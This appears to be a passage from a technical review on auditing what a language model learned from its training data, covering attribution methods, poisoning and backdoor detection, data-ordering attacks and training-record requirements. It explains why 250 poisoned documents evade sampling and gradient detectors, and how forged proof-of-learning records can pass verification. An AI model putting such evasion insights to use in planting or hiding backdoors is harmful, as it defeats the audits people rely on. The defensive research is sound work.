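A training example can also affect how much runs differ. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, half of the finished models comply with 20% of harmful requests and the other half with none. Without the document, every model complies with 10%. The document doesn't change the average compliance rate, but it doubles the rate of the worst models.

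Mlodozeniec and colleagues developed distributional attribution to detect such effects. It estimates how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results over training runs, rather than just one result or the average. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they identified images whose removal greatly changed the variance of a prediction but hardly changed its mean, and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining. In a simpler regression task, the point that moved the average most was not the one that changed the distribution most.

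They also argue that when attribution methods fail to predict the effect of deleting one example, the reason may just be too much noise. If deletion shifts the average result by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, an experiment needs about 1,570 runs with the example and as many without it to detect the shift with 80% probability.

Panda and colleagues show how unstable ordinary scores can be. They trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Their alternative, f-INE, measures how easily a statistical test could distinguish training with an example from training without it. The score is

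μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b),

where a is the rate of false alarms, b the rate of misses, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses half the time, μ is about 1.6. If the example makes no difference, μ is 0.

To test the method on a language model, the researchers added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. The 20% of examples with the highest scores included more than 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% for an existing method that averages gradient similarity over checkpoints. The new method's scores also varied less between seeds. An auditor who read only the top-scoring 20% would still miss more than a third of the planted examples.

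A single number, μ, can summarize an example's influence only because many small, nearly identical steps add up to a Gaussian result, by the central limit theorem. Under the jump view, the steps would not add up this way. If one update dominated the run, two examples with the same μ could carry very different risks.

### Attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data, so an example that changes the model also changes what it tries next. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that standard methods ignore this effect, and the resulting error may compound from round to round. They therefore attribute behaviour only within one round of data collection and training. This can show which attempts helped in that round, but not which attempt started a trend many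 rounds earlier.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. It introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word. Brief fine-tuning on ten examples planted the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some attempts containing the second word received a bonus reward. A good attribution method should rank the attempts that received the bonus highest.

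For several methods, about 40% of the highest-ranked attempts had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, did equally well in two of three runs. Under GRPO, the training method, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients, so the methods were identifying the steps in which the model learned something. Within those steps, no method picked out the rewarded attempts better than chance, because every attempt in a step shared one combined gradient.

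Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each attempt. The table shows how often each score ranked an attempt with the behaviour above one without it from the same group, after correcting for each text's probability under the model. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

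Neither score worked in all three runs. When Nautiyal generated new attempts from the same checkpoint of run 2, the direction score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so the result for even a single model depended on which attempts were sampled. Nautiyal also had to use generated attempts instead of the ones the model had learned from, because the training logs had kept only hashes, which are short codes computed from each text.

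In earlier runs with a closely related setup, removing the rewarded attempts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random attempts had no effect. The rewarded attempts therefore mattered as a group, but the attribution methods could not identify them. The gradient of the trigger word's own tokens did point in the expected direction in every run, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole attempts. The study covers only one small model and an artificial behaviour.

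### Looking for 250 documents

An auditor without attribution scores might simply read a random sample of the data. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens. If all documents were that long, the largest model's training text would consist of about 155 million documents. A random sample of m documents contains at least one poisoned document with probability

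1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^m.

| Documents in the sample | Chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 1,860,000 | 95% |

The auditor would also have to recognize the document as poisoned. A page that ends in random tokens may look like one of many damaged web pages. If the auditor does recognize it and the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search can find the others. Without such a search, sampling would do little to remove the backdoor. To cut the 250 poisoned documents to fewer than 100, at which the attack failed, the auditor would have to find 151, which means reading about 60% of the dataset.

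Searching for large gradients can find some kinds of bad data. Wrongly labelled images tend to have large gradients because the model keeps getting them wrong, and Panda and colleagues found them with a related score when 20% of the labels were wrong. Random tokens are also hard to predict, so documents that teach a model to produce gibberish may have large gradients too. But many harmless documents, such as tables of numbers or text in rare languages, also have large gradients. A fluent poisoned document might have an ordinary gradient, and if rare examples act through many steps, it can affect the model without a large one.

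The usual training logs would be even less helpful, because they record only the gradient of each whole batch. In a batch of 1,024 documents, one with a gradient ten times the usual size contributes about a third as much to the batch gradient as the ordinary noise does.

*GradSentry* (2026) tests a different property of the gradient in fine-tuning. Poisoned examples tend to spread their gradient evenly over many directions, while clean ones concentrate it in a few. In six tests on three question-answering datasets, the method caught every poisoned example, even though the attackers knew about it and tried to disguise their examples. It flagged almost no clean examples on two of the datasets, but on the third, about 43% of the examples it flagged were clean.

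A detector that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would be acceptable for a small fine-tuning set, but poison is so rare in pretraining data that false alarms would far outnumber real detections. In a corpus of about 155 million documents, a detector with that error rate that caught all 250 poisoned documents would also raise 155,000 false alarms, or 620 for every poisoned document.

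### When the dataset contains nothing to find

Even a complete inspection of the data can miss the cause of a behaviour. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker who controls only how a training program selects and orders its examples can damage a model or plant a backdoor in it. Every example in the unchanged dataset is genuine and correctly labelled. The attack works because a batch of ordinary examples can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of poisoned ones.

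The researchers demonstrated this on small image and text classifiers, and the backdoors only on images. The results may not carry over to language models, which are trained with far larger batches and often on each document only once. The backdoors also required a deliberately chosen data order, so they don't show that a random shuffle is likely to plant one. But they do show that a model trained on a clean dataset can still have a backdoor. An auditor who wants to rule out this kind of attack needs evidence about the order in which the model was trained on the data.

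In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that developers commit to a random seed before training. If the seed determines the order of the training data, a developer can't later choose an order that produces a particular behaviour. They also test whether a given example was in the training data by using models' tendency to temporarily fit recent examples unusually well.

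### Records an auditor would need

To study what a particular model learned from, an auditor has to reconstruct its training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the information needed for this a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the sequence of data and snapshots of the weights. The evidence on optimizers and loss spikes suggests that an auditor needs more information than this.

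| Record | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Contents and order of every batch | Count how often and when the model saw an example |
| Random seeds and training code | Check that the order was really random |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's running averages | Replay a stretch of training with and without one update |
| Skipped batches | Exclude data that the model never learned from |
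| Rollbacks and discarded branches | Tell which updates led to the finished model |
| Text and reward of each attempt in reinforcement learning | Score the attempts that the model actually learned from |

If an auditor had a log of all the batches processed but no list of rollbacks, their count of exposures would include some from training that was later discarded.

Some of these records need very little storage. A list of 155 million document numbers in training order, at eight bytes each, takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. A checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 156 gigabytes if it holds the weights and both AdamW averages in 32-bit precision. Over a run of 130,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 20 terabytes, and saving one at every step would take about 20 petabytes. Developers could save checkpoints occasionally and recompute the steps between them,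 if the code and hardware reproduce the calculations closely enough.

Public records already allow some analysis. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints per model and the sequence of training data. They estimated how far each example moved the weights towards their final values, then compared these estimates with exact values for the smallest model over three stretches of 1,000 steps. The correlation was 0.62 near the start of training and 0.95 late in training. An auditor would therefore need checkpoints closer together early in training, when small events can matter most.

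An outside auditor also has to know that the records are genuine. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, a scheme in which a developer hands over checkpoints, the indices of the data used between them and the optimizer's state. The verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that each rerun leads to the next checkpoint. The scheme has no formal security guarantee, and *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which a dishonest developer could fabricate records that pass the check using less computation than honest training. Rerunning all of the training would be safer but would take as much computation as the original.

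### What disclosure rules ask for

Current rules on training data mostly concern where the data came from. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators that covers where the data came from, how they selected and filtered it, how they trained the model and how much computing power they used.

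California's Assembly Bill 2013, also from 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets. The summary covers the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected and first used them.

These rules could help an auditor judge what a model is likely to learn from a dataset, although a summary is far too coarse to reveal 250 documents. Neither law requires developers to keep batch orders, seeds, intermediate checkpoints, optimizer states or lists of rollbacks. The AI Act lets the Commission request further information it needs to check compliance, which might include such records if the developer kept them.
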